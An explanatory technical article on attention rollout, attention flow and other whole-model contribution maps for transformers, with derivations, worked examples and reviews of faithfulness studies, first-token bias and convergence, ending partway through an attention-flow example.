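# Attention rollout and other whole-model maps of transformers: how they work and what they leave out

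## What happens inside a transformer layer and what a whole-model map summarises

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and revises those vectors layer by layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a table of attention weights. Each weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that the head gives to a source token when it updates another token's vector. Researchers often display these tables as heat maps to try to show which words a prediction depended on.

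A single input produces many such tables. LLaMA-3.2-3B, the largest of the language models tested in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 672 tables for every text. Whole-model maps condense them into one. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, the first two methods for language models that most later work builds on. Later methods add parts of the network that these two leave out. The easiest way to see what those parts do is to follow one vector through one layer.

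### From a layer's input to its output

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", so information about "key" has to reach the position from which the model makes its prediction. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i` as it enters a layer. This vector has 768 entries in BERT-base, the 2018 model on which researchers tested most of the early methods.

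Each head $h$ first compares position $i$ with every position $j$. It turns $x_i$ into a query and $x_j$ into a key, takes their dot product, and applies a softmax, which converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\alpha^h_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q^h(x_i)\cdot k^h(x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, usually 64 in models of this kind. The weights settle only the proportions. What a source token supplies is its transformed value vector, which the head obtains by applying a value projection $W_V$ and an output projection $W_O$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write it as:

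$$f^h(x_j) = \left(x_j W_V^h + b_V^h\right) W_O^h$$

The attention block multiplies each of these vectors by its weight and adds them up over all tokens and all heads:

$$a_i = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j)$$

The residual connection, a path that carries a block's input around the block, then adds the token's old vector to the result:

$$y_i = x_i + a_i$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, rescales each dimension by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$ (the sign $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry):

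$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(y_i) = \frac{y_i-\mu(y_i)}{\sigma(y_i)}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Next comes the MLP block, a feed-forward network of two linear maps with a non-linear activation function $\phi$ between them:

$$u_i = \phi\left(z_i W_1 + b_1\right) W_2 + b_2$$

A second residual connection and a second normalisation, with gains of its own, complete the layer:

$$x_i^{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}(z_i + u_i)$$

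Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between tokens. The residual additions, the normalisations and the MLP block act on the vector at position $i$ alone. They still matter for a whole-model map because that vector already contains information from several tokens, and they can strengthen one token's contribution and weaken another's. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *TensorLens* that attention mixes tokens while the MLP block mixes the dimensions within a token's vector, and that no single token-by-token matrix can represent both.

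The order above is called post-norm because normalisation follows each residual addition, as in the original transformer and in BERT. Xiong, Yang and colleagues showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) that this order produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so training needs a warm-up phase with small learning rates. On a German–English translation task, their post-norm model scored 8.45 on the BLEU quality measure without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models avoid the problem by normalising the input of each block and leaving the residual path unnormalised.

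| Stage | Post-norm | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input to attention | $x_i$ | $\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$ |
| After attention and first residual addition | $z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + a_i)$ | $y_i = x_i + a_i$ |
| Input to the MLP block | $z_i$ | $\mathrm{LN}(y_i)$ |
| Output of the layer | $\mathrm{LN}(z_i + u_i)$ | $y_i + u_i$ |
| After the last layer | nothing further | one final $\mathrm{LN}$ |

Pre-norm is now the common choice. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) leaves post-norm out of its analysis because modern transformers have moved on from it, and *Peri-LN* (2025) uses Llama 3 as its example of pre-norm. In a pre-norm model, the original embedding and the output of every block add up along one unbroken path, and the vectors can grow very large with depth. A post-norm model rescales the running sum at each normalisation, so a formula derived for BERT, which is post-norm,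 needs reordering before it fits Llama. Reordering isn't enough for some recent models that normalise both the input and the output of each block, or for Pythia and Phi-1.5, which run attention and the MLP block side by side on the same input.

Models also differ in which tokens a head can attend to. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to the whole text. A decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts the next token, and a causal mask sets the attention weights on all later tokens to zero. Every position can then attend to the first token but only the final position can attend to the last, so early tokens tend to collect weight regardless of their importance. Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, but they warned that rollout and flow would inherit this bias in a decoder and advised correcting for the number of tokens available at each position.

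### Why one layer's attention says little about the input

In the first layer, a weight on position $j$ is a weight on the token there, but from the second layer on it is a weight on the vector that earlier layers have produced at that position. If a head in layer 5 gives most of its weight to the position of "cabinets", it may be collecting information about "key" that an earlier layer put there.

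Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes in BERT-base. They took the gradient of each deeper vector with respect to each input embedding and turned the lengths of these gradients into shares:

$$c^{\,l}_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial x_i^{\,l} / \partial x_j^{\,0} \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial x_i^{\,l} / \partial x_k^{\,0} \right\rVert}$$

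Across 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, the median share of a token in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. The measure is biased towards context because it adds up the lengths of about 58 separate contributions per text, including those that would partly cancel. Even with these small shares, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search recovered 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's vectors. The position of "cabinets" therefore usually remains recognisable as "cabinets", but not everything a head takes from that position can be credited to that word.

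Abnar and Zuidema saw the consequence in their six-layer verb model. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the effect of removing each word with the attention weights of the classification token, a special token whose final vector the classifier uses. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and 0.10, −0.11 and −0.09 in layers 2 to 4, and it recovered only to 0.29 in the last. Individual sentences varied widely around these averages.

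In a long text, even a single head's output does not determine its attention weights. The transformed value vectors of a head of width 64 span at most 64 dimensions, so in a text of more than 64 tokens some of them are linear combinations of others. Brunner and colleagues proved that from 66 tokens on, infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to 1 give exactly the same head output, so a heat map shows only one of them.

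### Contribution maps and the two choices behind them

A contribution map is a table whose entry $(i, j)$ gives the contribution of input token $j$ to the output at position $i$. Usually only one row is of interest. In an encoder with a classifier, it is the row of the classification token, and in a decoder, it is the row of the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. The output can be the final vector or the score of one answer. A map of the final vector gives the same explanation for why the verb model predicted "singular" as for why it did not predict "plural". A map of one answer's score can separate the words that raised that score from the words that lowered it.

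Every method needs a way to score contributions within a layer and a way to combine the scores across layers (aggregation). In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) call these the local and global levels of analysis. The two choices are largely independent. Atad and colleagues, for example, paired four ways of scoring within a layer with two ways of combining layers and obtained eight different maps of the same model. This independence makes it hard to tell whether a map fails because its layer scores are wrong or because the method of combining them is too crude.

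The methods differ most clearly in how much of the layer they include. Kobayashi and colleagues published a first norm-based map in 2020 that covered only the attention heads, then expanded it in 2021 to cover more of the layer. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the end of the layer but left out the MLP block. All the methods below use the attention weights.

| Method | Value and output projections | First residual connection | First layer normalisation | MLP block | Second residual connection and normalisation | Output layer | How layers combine |
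|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout (2020) | no | fixed at one half | no | no | no | no | matrix product |
| Attention flow (2020) | no | fixed at one half | no | no | no | no | maximum flow |
| Norm-based map (2020) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | single layers only |
| Norm-based map (2021) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | single layers only |
| GlobEnc (2022) | yes | yes | yes | only through the scale of the second normalisation | yes | no | matrix product |
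| DecompX (2023) | yes | yes | yes | yes, in linear form | yes | yes | vectors carried through the layers |
| TensorLens (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes, in linear form | yes | yes | product of linear operators |

Every method in the table, even the most complete, treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the tokens. The maps therefore leave out any effect a word has on the output by drawing weight away from another word or by changing the query at a position it has been mixed into.

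### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

Faithfulness is how well a contribution map matches what drives the model's output, and a map can look sensible without being faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use nearly the same definition, accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input, and argue that it leaves much unspecified. Suppose a film review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict. An explanation that names only "superb" gets a perfect score on *sufficiency*, because the model reaches the same verdict from that word alone. It gets zero on *comprehensiveness*, which measures how far the model's score falls when the named words are removed, because "wonderful" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria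 can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention on the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have seen that kind of intervention in training. Few of the maps in the table would meet the second condition on a decoder that never saw masked text. Attribution methods still need some outside check, because they often contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

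Tests of whole-model maps mostly rely on three yardsticks:

- **Removing one token.** The tester replaces each token in turn with a placeholder and records how much the probability of the correct class changes. Abnar and Zuidema, who call this blank-out, then correlate the changes with the map's scores.
- **Gradient saliency.** A token's importance is the gradient of the output score with respect to the token's embedding, often multiplied by the embedding, as in the GlobEnc formula $\lVert \partial y_c/\partial e_i \odot e_i \rVert_2$. Testers count a high rank correlation with saliency in a map's favour, although saliency is itself just another attribution method.
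- **The deletion test.** The tester masks tokens in order of their score, highest first, and measures how fast the model's output changes; Atad and colleagues mask up to 30% of the input. With a faithful map the first few deletions do the most damage, but heavily masked text may be unlike anything the model has met before.

The first two yardsticks were already central to a dispute over whether attention weights explain anything at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word, and that very different weights often led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked these substitute weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued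 that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. When they trained a model to produce rival weights and fed both sets to a simpler word-by-word classifier, the original weights worked clearly better on three of four datasets and equally well on the fourth. The dispute has not ended, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no decisive theoretical support for either side. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out, the 2019 experiments mainly used recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. They therefore could not test how attention should be combined across layers.

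## Attention rollout: multiplying attention matrices across layers

Attention rollout multiplies a model's attention matrices across layers. It needs only the attention weights, so it works on almost any transformer and takes only a few lines of code. But in a deep model the product has nearly the same row for every output position, and in a decoder it assigns most of the attribution to the first token, regardless of the text.

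### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema build the map of a model with $L$ layers in four steps:

1. In each layer $l$, average the attention weights of all heads. This gives one matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the average weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Each row sums to 1.
2. Average this matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity stands for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its old vector.
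3. Multiply the resulting matrices from the first layer to the last, placing each later layer on the left.
4. Read off the row of the output position of interest.

In symbols:

$$B^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = B^{(L)} B^{(L-1)} \cdots B^{(1)}$$

The factor of one half normalises the rows. If attention simply added a weighted average of the tokens' vectors to each token's old vector, a layer would turn the vectors $V$ into $V + \bar A V = (\bar A + I)V$. Each row of $\bar A + I$ sums to 2, so dividing by 2 makes it sum to 1. Abnar and Zuidema did not measure how large the two terms, $V$ and $\bar A V$, are in a trained model.

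Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer for simplicity, but it can also be applied to a single head. The head's matrix is then multiplied by the rollout of all the layers below it, where the heads are still averaged. Following one head through every layer would be wrong because the outputs of all heads mix before the next layer begins.

### A worked example and the paths behind it

Take a text of three tokens and a model of two layers. Suppose that step 2 has produced this matrix for layer 1 and this first row for layer 2:

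$$B^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{(2)}_{1} = (0.6,\; 0.3,\; 0.1)$$

The contribution of token 1 to the output at position 1 is then:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.51$$

The same calculation gives 0.345 for token 2 and 0.145 for token 3, and the three shares sum to 1. Each of the three products in the formula belongs to one path. Information from token 1 can stay at position 1 through both layers (0.48), or it can move to position 2 or 3 in layer 1 and return in layer 2 (0.015 each). In general, an entry of $R$ multiplies the weights along every path from input token $j$ to output position $i$ and adds up the results:

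$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} B^{(L)}_{i,k_{L-1}} \cdots B^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, B^{(1)}_{k_1,j}$$

For $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, each entry of the rollout matrix covers $n^{L-1}$ paths. A ten-token sentence in a six-layer model has 100,000 paths per entry, and the matrix product sums their weights without listing each path.

Including the identity matrix can change which token ranks highest. In the example, undoing step 2 gives position 1's original layer 2 weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so most of its attention went to position 2. Multiplying the original matrices without the identity gives (0.24, 0.58, 0.18), which ranks token 2 highest. When the identity has a weight of one half, token 1 ranks highest instead.

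The one half can be read as a fair coin toss that decides whether to apply or skip each layer's attention. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rollout is the average over all possible outcomes of these tosses. In the example, token 1 gets a share of 1 if both layers are skipped, 0.6 if only layer 1 is applied, 0.2 if only layer 2 is, and 0.24 if both are. These four shares average 0.51. The rollout of a 12-layer model is thus an average over shortened models that apply six attention layers on average.

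### The assumptions

Rollout would be exact in a very plain network. If the value and output projections left every vector unchanged, and the model had no layer normalisation and no MLP blocks, the final vector at position $i$ would be exactly $2^L \sum_j R_{ij}\,x_j$, where $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$. Applying the method to a real transformer means accepting several assumptions:

- An attention weight measures how much a token supplies. In reality each weight multiplies a transformed value vector, and these vectors differ in length and can cancel one another.
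- Attention and the residual connection contribute equally, in every layer and for every token.
- All heads matter equally, even if one adds a long vector to the result and another adds almost nothing.
- Layer normalisation and the MLP blocks leave the shares unchanged.
- Every contribution is positive. $R$ has no negative entries, so a word that lowers the score of an answer looks the same as a word that raises it.

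The first assumption fails even in a purely linear network if the projections change the vectors. Two paths from the same token may pass through attention different numbers of times. Each pass multiplies the token's vector by another matrix, so the two paths deliver different vectors, and a single number cannot describe their sum. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise interpreting the results cautiously because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

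### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema's verb model has six layers, with eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 entries. It uses GPT-2's blocks without the causal mask and gets 96% of the verbs right. They compared rollout and flow with single-token removal and gradients, using the same 2,000 sentences as for raw attention. The table gives the average rank correlations after each layer.

| Yardstick | Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
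|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

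In the last layer, rollout agrees with single-token removal far better than raw attention does. Attention flow reaches the same level by layer 3 and agrees with the gradients somewhat better than rollout does. Abnar and Zuidema therefore call flow the more reliable of the two. Across sentences, the standard deviation of rollout's last-layer correlation was 0.24 for removal and 0.31 for gradients.

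As the first column shows, raw attention in layer 1 of this model scores 0.69 and 0.53, almost as much as a full six-layer rollout. Rollout scores only 0.32 and 0.22 in the same layer, although the only change there is the added identity matrix. In the classification token's row, the identity raises that token's own entry and leaves the order of the others unchanged, so the whole drop must come from that one token moving up the ranking. The token's share shrinks as more layers enter the product, because the part that comes from skipping every layer falls from 1/2 after one layer to 1/64 after six. Some of rollout's improvement with depth may simply be this distortion fading.

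Results on single sentences were also mixed. In "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a proper noun), the model correctly predicted a singular verb, and both rollout and flow gave high scores to the subject "article" but also to the misleading plural "systems". In a sentence the model got wrong, both maps highlighted a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, which could explain the error. Abnar and Zuidema also hid a pronoun from a pre-trained BERT model and checked whether the maps pointed to the person its prediction implied. Both maps matched BERT's preference between "his" and "her" in "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", but only flow did in "Mary convinced John of [mask] love".

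Rollout and flow lost almost all of their advantage over raw attention on DistilBERT, a smaller six-layer version of BERT that is closer to the models in practical use. The model was fine-tuned for sentiment and tested on 100 film-review sentences. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The strong results of 2020 therefore come from one small model on one grammatical task, where the answer usually depends on a single word.

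### Why the rows converge with depth

Each factor in the product is a row-stochastic matrix: its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1. Multiplying on the left by another such matrix replaces every row of the product with a weighted average of all its rows. Averaging can only bring the rows closer together, so after enough layers the row for "key" typically looks the same as the row for "cabinets", and a heat map of $R$ consists of vertical stripes.

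Uniform attention shows the speed. Suppose that every position gives a weight of $1/n$ to every token, and let $J$ be the matrix whose entries are all $1/n$. The rollout then has a simple form:

$$R = 2^{-L} I + \left(1 - 2^{-L}\right) J$$

Any two rows differ only in the $2^{-L}$ of weight that remains on each token's own position. This difference halves with every layer, to about 0.0002 after 12 layers and one millionth after 20.

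For attention that is not uniform, the Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart the rows still are. It takes the two most different rows $p_i$ and $p_k$ of a matrix $P$, adds up the absolute differences between their entries and halves the sum:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j \left| P_{ij} - P_{kj} \right|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap at all. In the worked example, layer 1 has a coefficient of 0.8, set by its first two rows. The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients, which gives an upper limit for the whole rollout:

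$$\kappa(R) \le 2^{-L} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \left(1 + \kappa(\bar A^{(l)})\right)$$

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) applied this classical theory to rollout and measured the coefficient in trained models. Their transformers predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and other clinical variables, with one token per variable and no causal mask. They trained models at nine depths, from 3 to 20 layers, three times per depth on data from 12,744 people, and averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. The table lists their coefficients beside $0.5^L$, the value for uniform attention. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in age that the model explains.

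| Layers | Measured coefficient | $0.5^L$ | $R^2$ on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The measured values are between 1.4 and 1.8 times $0.5^L$ at every depth. From 3 to 20 layers, the coefficient is multiplied by 0.504 per layer on average. Nearly all of this decline comes from the fixed one half in the algorithm rather than from what the models learned. Giving attention a smaller share would slow the decline. With uniform attention at a share of one tenth, the rows would still differ by 0.12 after 20 layers.

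Accuracy stayed level while the rows of the map became almost identical. That alone does not prove the map wrong, because these models average the vectors of all tokens before making a prediction, so they could work even if the vectors had become alike. Stronger evidence comes from BERT, where Brunner and colleagues could still identify most input tokens from the twelfth and last layer. At that depth, uniform attention would leave rollout rows only 0.0002 apart. The vectors in a trained model can therefore stay distinct long after the rows of its rollout have become almost identical.

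Even when the rows are identical, the common row can give more weight to some tokens than to others, so Biccari and colleagues study it separately and call it the propagation profile. They measured its distance from a uniform profile by adding up the absolute differences over all variables. The distance was between 0.13 and 0.16 in trained models, against 0.018 in models with random weights. Training clearly has an effect, but a small one, because at a distance of 0.15 only 7.5% of the total weight would have to move to make the profile uniform. The researchers did not measure the Dobrushin coefficient of the untrained models, so their data do not directly show how training affects the convergence itself.

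They also compared the profile with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input variables according to a rule from game theory. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their six top-ranked variables, compared with about 8% expected by chance. But over all 72 variables, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth. Rollout was also less stable than SHAP when they retrained a model from a different random start, with correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between runs. These results come from a single medical dataset and three runs per depth. On a second dataset, which they generated with ChatGPT, they found the same convergence and a moderate agreement with SHAP at several depths. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout can describe how attention spreads information but isn't a faithful explanation of a prediction.

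*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) uses this convergence deliberately. It proposes multiplying a single head's matrix by itself until all its rows converge to the same stationary row, then using that row to rank the tokens. The ranking, called TokenRank, is based on Google's PageRank, which treats a web page as important if important pages link to it. TokenRank is suited to finding which tokens matter to a text as a whole, but rollout is meant to show which tokens mattered to one particular output, and convergence erases that information. Averaging the layers' maps instead of multiplying them would avoid the convergence, but it would also ignore how information passes from one layer to the next.

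### Why the first token absorbs the credit in a decoder

The common row depends on the attention weights in an encoder, but in a decoder the causal mask fixes it in advance at (1, 0, 0, …). The first token can attend only to itself, so this is its row in every layer, and averaging with the identity matrix leaves it unchanged. Every later position can pass some of its share to the first token, which never passes any back.

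Two tokens are enough to show the effect. With uniform attention, the second token gives half of its attention to each, and after step 2 its row is (0.25, 0.75). In each layer it keeps three quarters of what it still had and loses the rest to the first token. After $L$ layers, the second token's row is:

$$\left(1 - 0.75^L,\; 0.75^L\right)$$

The first token holds 82% of the row after 6 layers, 97% after 12, and 99.97% after 28, the depth of LLaMA-3.2-3B.

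A longer text does little to keep rollout from concentrating on the first token. In the coin-toss picture, a walk starts at the last position and, in each layer that applies its attention, jumps to a random position at or before the current one. Each jump roughly halves the distance to the beginning, so the average number of jumps needed to reach the first token grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It is about 4 for 10 tokens, 7 for 256 and 9 for 2,048. In a 36-layer model, the walk makes 18 jumps on average.

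Attention in trained decoders is usually far from uniform, but it often favours the first token even more than uniform attention would. In a model tested in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first token received the largest attention weight in 53% of all combinations of a head and an attending position. The paper traces this to the mask and to the softmax, which forces each head to distribute a total weight of 1 across the tokens. When the researchers trained a model without the mask among the first ten tokens, the fifth token became dominant instead. Such tokens are known as attention sinks, and rollout counts all the weight they receive as a contribution to the output.

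Abnar and Zuidema advised a correction for decoders but gave no formula for it and did not test one. A correction inside each layer cannot fully solve the problem. As long as the mask stays in place and each row sums to 1, the first row's only entry must be 1, so credit keeps accumulating on the first token, though perhaps more slowly.

The other option is to correct the finished map by comparing it with what uniform attention would produce for the same depth and length. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for this case. With the residual share at one half, the first token's share in row $n$ is:

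$$R_{n,1} = \sum_{m=1}^{n} (-1)^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{m-1} \left(\frac{1 + 1/m}{2}\right)^{L}$$

For $n = 2$ this reduces to $1 - 0.75^L$. For the tenth token in a 12-layer model it gives 85%, so a rollout that assigned 85% to the first of ten tokens would show only the effect of the mask. Dividing by this baseline would be easy for short texts but unreliable in deep models, because for most of the other tokens it would mean dividing one tiny number by another.

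### What the theory of position bias adds

Researchers have recently studied the same matrix products as a possible explanation for "lost in the middle", the weakness where language models often make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long text than of information in the middle. This work is in effect a test of rollout on modern decoders.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed models that consist only of attention, without residual connections. They proved that the product of causal attention matrices always converges to the first token. If every permitted attention weight is at least $\varepsilon$, the share of a later token $j$ in any row shrinks at least as fast as:

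$$\left(A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}\right)_{ij} \le C\left(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon\right)^{t}$$

Here $C$ is a constant below 1. The proof depends on the softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every layer moves some of the credit towards the beginning. The convergence does not depend on the content of the text. Limiting each token to a sliding window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not stop it, because information can still reach the end of the text in several short steps. If the model lets all tokens attend to a whole prefix, such as an instruction at the start, the credit ends up spread across the prefix tokens.

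Positional encodings, which represent the order of the tokens, work against this drift if they favour recent tokens. ALiBi, a common design, lowers the attention score by $m$ for each position of distance between two tokens. Wu and colleagues estimate that after $t$ layers, the token with the greatest influence lies about $t/(e^m - 1)$ positions back. At $m = 0.8$, the value in their experiments, this peak moves back by roughly 0.8 positions with each added layer. As layers are added, the largest weights in the product therefore shift from recent tokens to early ones, even if every layer gives more weight to recent tokens.

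Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to look up the label of one item among eight. The position of the right item was random in training, yet deeper networks were better at finding it when it was near the beginning. But the predicted collapse does not occur in large pre-trained models, and they left this as an open problem.

Herasimchyk and colleagues proposed an answer by putting the residual connection back with an adjustable weight. They replace the one half with a share $\lambda_t$ for attention in layer $t$:

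$$R^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Under mathematical conditions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, the result depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. Later tokens keep part of their share if the sum stays finite as layers are added, but the first token's share approaches 100% if the sum grows without limit. The sum grows without limit for any fixed $\lambda_t$ above zero, including the one half used in standard rollout, so adding the identity matrix delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

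They then compared three versions of the product with measured influence in ten decoders of 3 to 176 billion parameters, including models from the BLOOM, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They measured influence as the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input token, averaged over many 256-token texts. The distance between two profiles is how far weight would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. It is 0 for identical profiles and 1 if one puts all its weight on the first token and the other puts all its weight on the last.

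| Share given to attention | Mean distance to gradients (30 model and dataset pairs) | Mean distance to single-token removal (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| One half, as in rollout | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On these models, the one-half rule was hardly better than leaving out the residual connection. The measured influence often peaked at both ends of the text, while the one-half rule put most of the weight near the beginning. Replacing the half with a measured share removed about 85% of the error. The two reference measures differed by only 0.06 on average, so the choice between them hardly affects the result.

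The failure varied more between models on longer texts. At 2,048 tokens, the one-half rule had a distance of 0.74 for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B but only 0.15 for the 30-layer BLOOM-7B, where the measured share did little better, at 0.14. The one-half rule is weakest in deep models, as the theory predicts.

The comparison covers only part of what people use rollout for. It uses average profiles over many texts, so it tests whether a method can identify where influential tokens tend to be, but not whether it can find the influential word in one sentence. Herasimchyk and colleagues also did not multiply plain attention weights. For the ALiBi models they removed the content of the text from the attention scores, and for the others they included the value and output projections. However, all three versions used the same matrices, so the large difference between them comes from the residual share.

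Chowdhury's study seems to support a fixed residual share before training, but less so after it. Chowdhury computed the gradients of a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights over 2,048 tokens and found a U-shape. A formula with uniform attention and a fixed residual share predicted the order of the positions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The peak at the end is visible because the plot uses a logarithmic scale. With a residual share of one half, the formula gives the last token about 6 parts in 100 million of the total, some 85 times as much as its neighbour. A map that ranks tokens could show this upturn, but a heat map of the shares would show a single bright cell at the first token. After training, the gradients kept their overall U-shape and gained sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks appeared at the boundaries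 between them, which a formula based only on position cannot predict.

Measurements inside trained models also fit poorly with a growing preference for the first token. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each input position affects the next-word prediction through each layer. The preference for recent tokens increased steadily with depth, while the preference for early tokens was slight and faded. The pattern held even when they scrambled the words. Their results do not directly contradict rollout, because they measured each layer separately, whereas rollout accumulates influence from the input upwards. But if the later layers mostly work with recent tokens, a product that shifts weight towards the first token with every layer describes them poorly.

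## Attention flow and gradient-weighted maps

Attention flow, the second method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses the same layer matrices as rollout but treats their entries as limits instead of proportions. Like rollout, it uses only attention weights. Gradient-weighted maps keep rollout's multiplication but rescale each attention weight by its effect on the answer being explained. The gradients bring in much more of the model, but the best-known method that uses them barely traces information across layers.

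### Attention weights as capacities

A flow network is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges, like pipes, each with a capacity. In attention flow, every position in every layer is a node. The edge from position $i$ in one layer to position $j$ in the layer below has the capacity $B_{ij}$, the attention weight after averaging with the identity matrix. Flow starts at an output position and ends at one input token, and it has to obey two rules. No edge $(u,v)$ can carry more than its capacity $c_{uv}$, and every node in between must pass on exactly what it receives:

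$$0 \le f_{uv} \le c_{uv}, \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw}$$

The token's score is the largest total that can arrive under these rules. The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Look for a path from the output position to the token on which every edge has spare capacity.
2. Send as much along it as its narrowest edge allows, and subtract that amount from the spare capacity of each edge.
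3. Repeat. A later path may cancel flow sent earlier over an edge if rerouting makes room for more.
4. Stop when no path is left.

The edge with the smallest capacity limits the flow along a path, because the same flow passes through every edge in turn. A path with edges of 0.6 and 0.8 can carry 0.6, whereas rollout multiplies them and gets 0.48. The difference grows with depth. A path with twelve edges of 0.5 can still carry 0.5, but the product of those edges is about 0.0002.

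In the three-token example, the edges from output position 1 have capacities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With only two layers, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so the flow to that token is the sum of the smallest capacity on each path.

| Path through | Layer 2 edge | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.6 | min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 | min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1 |
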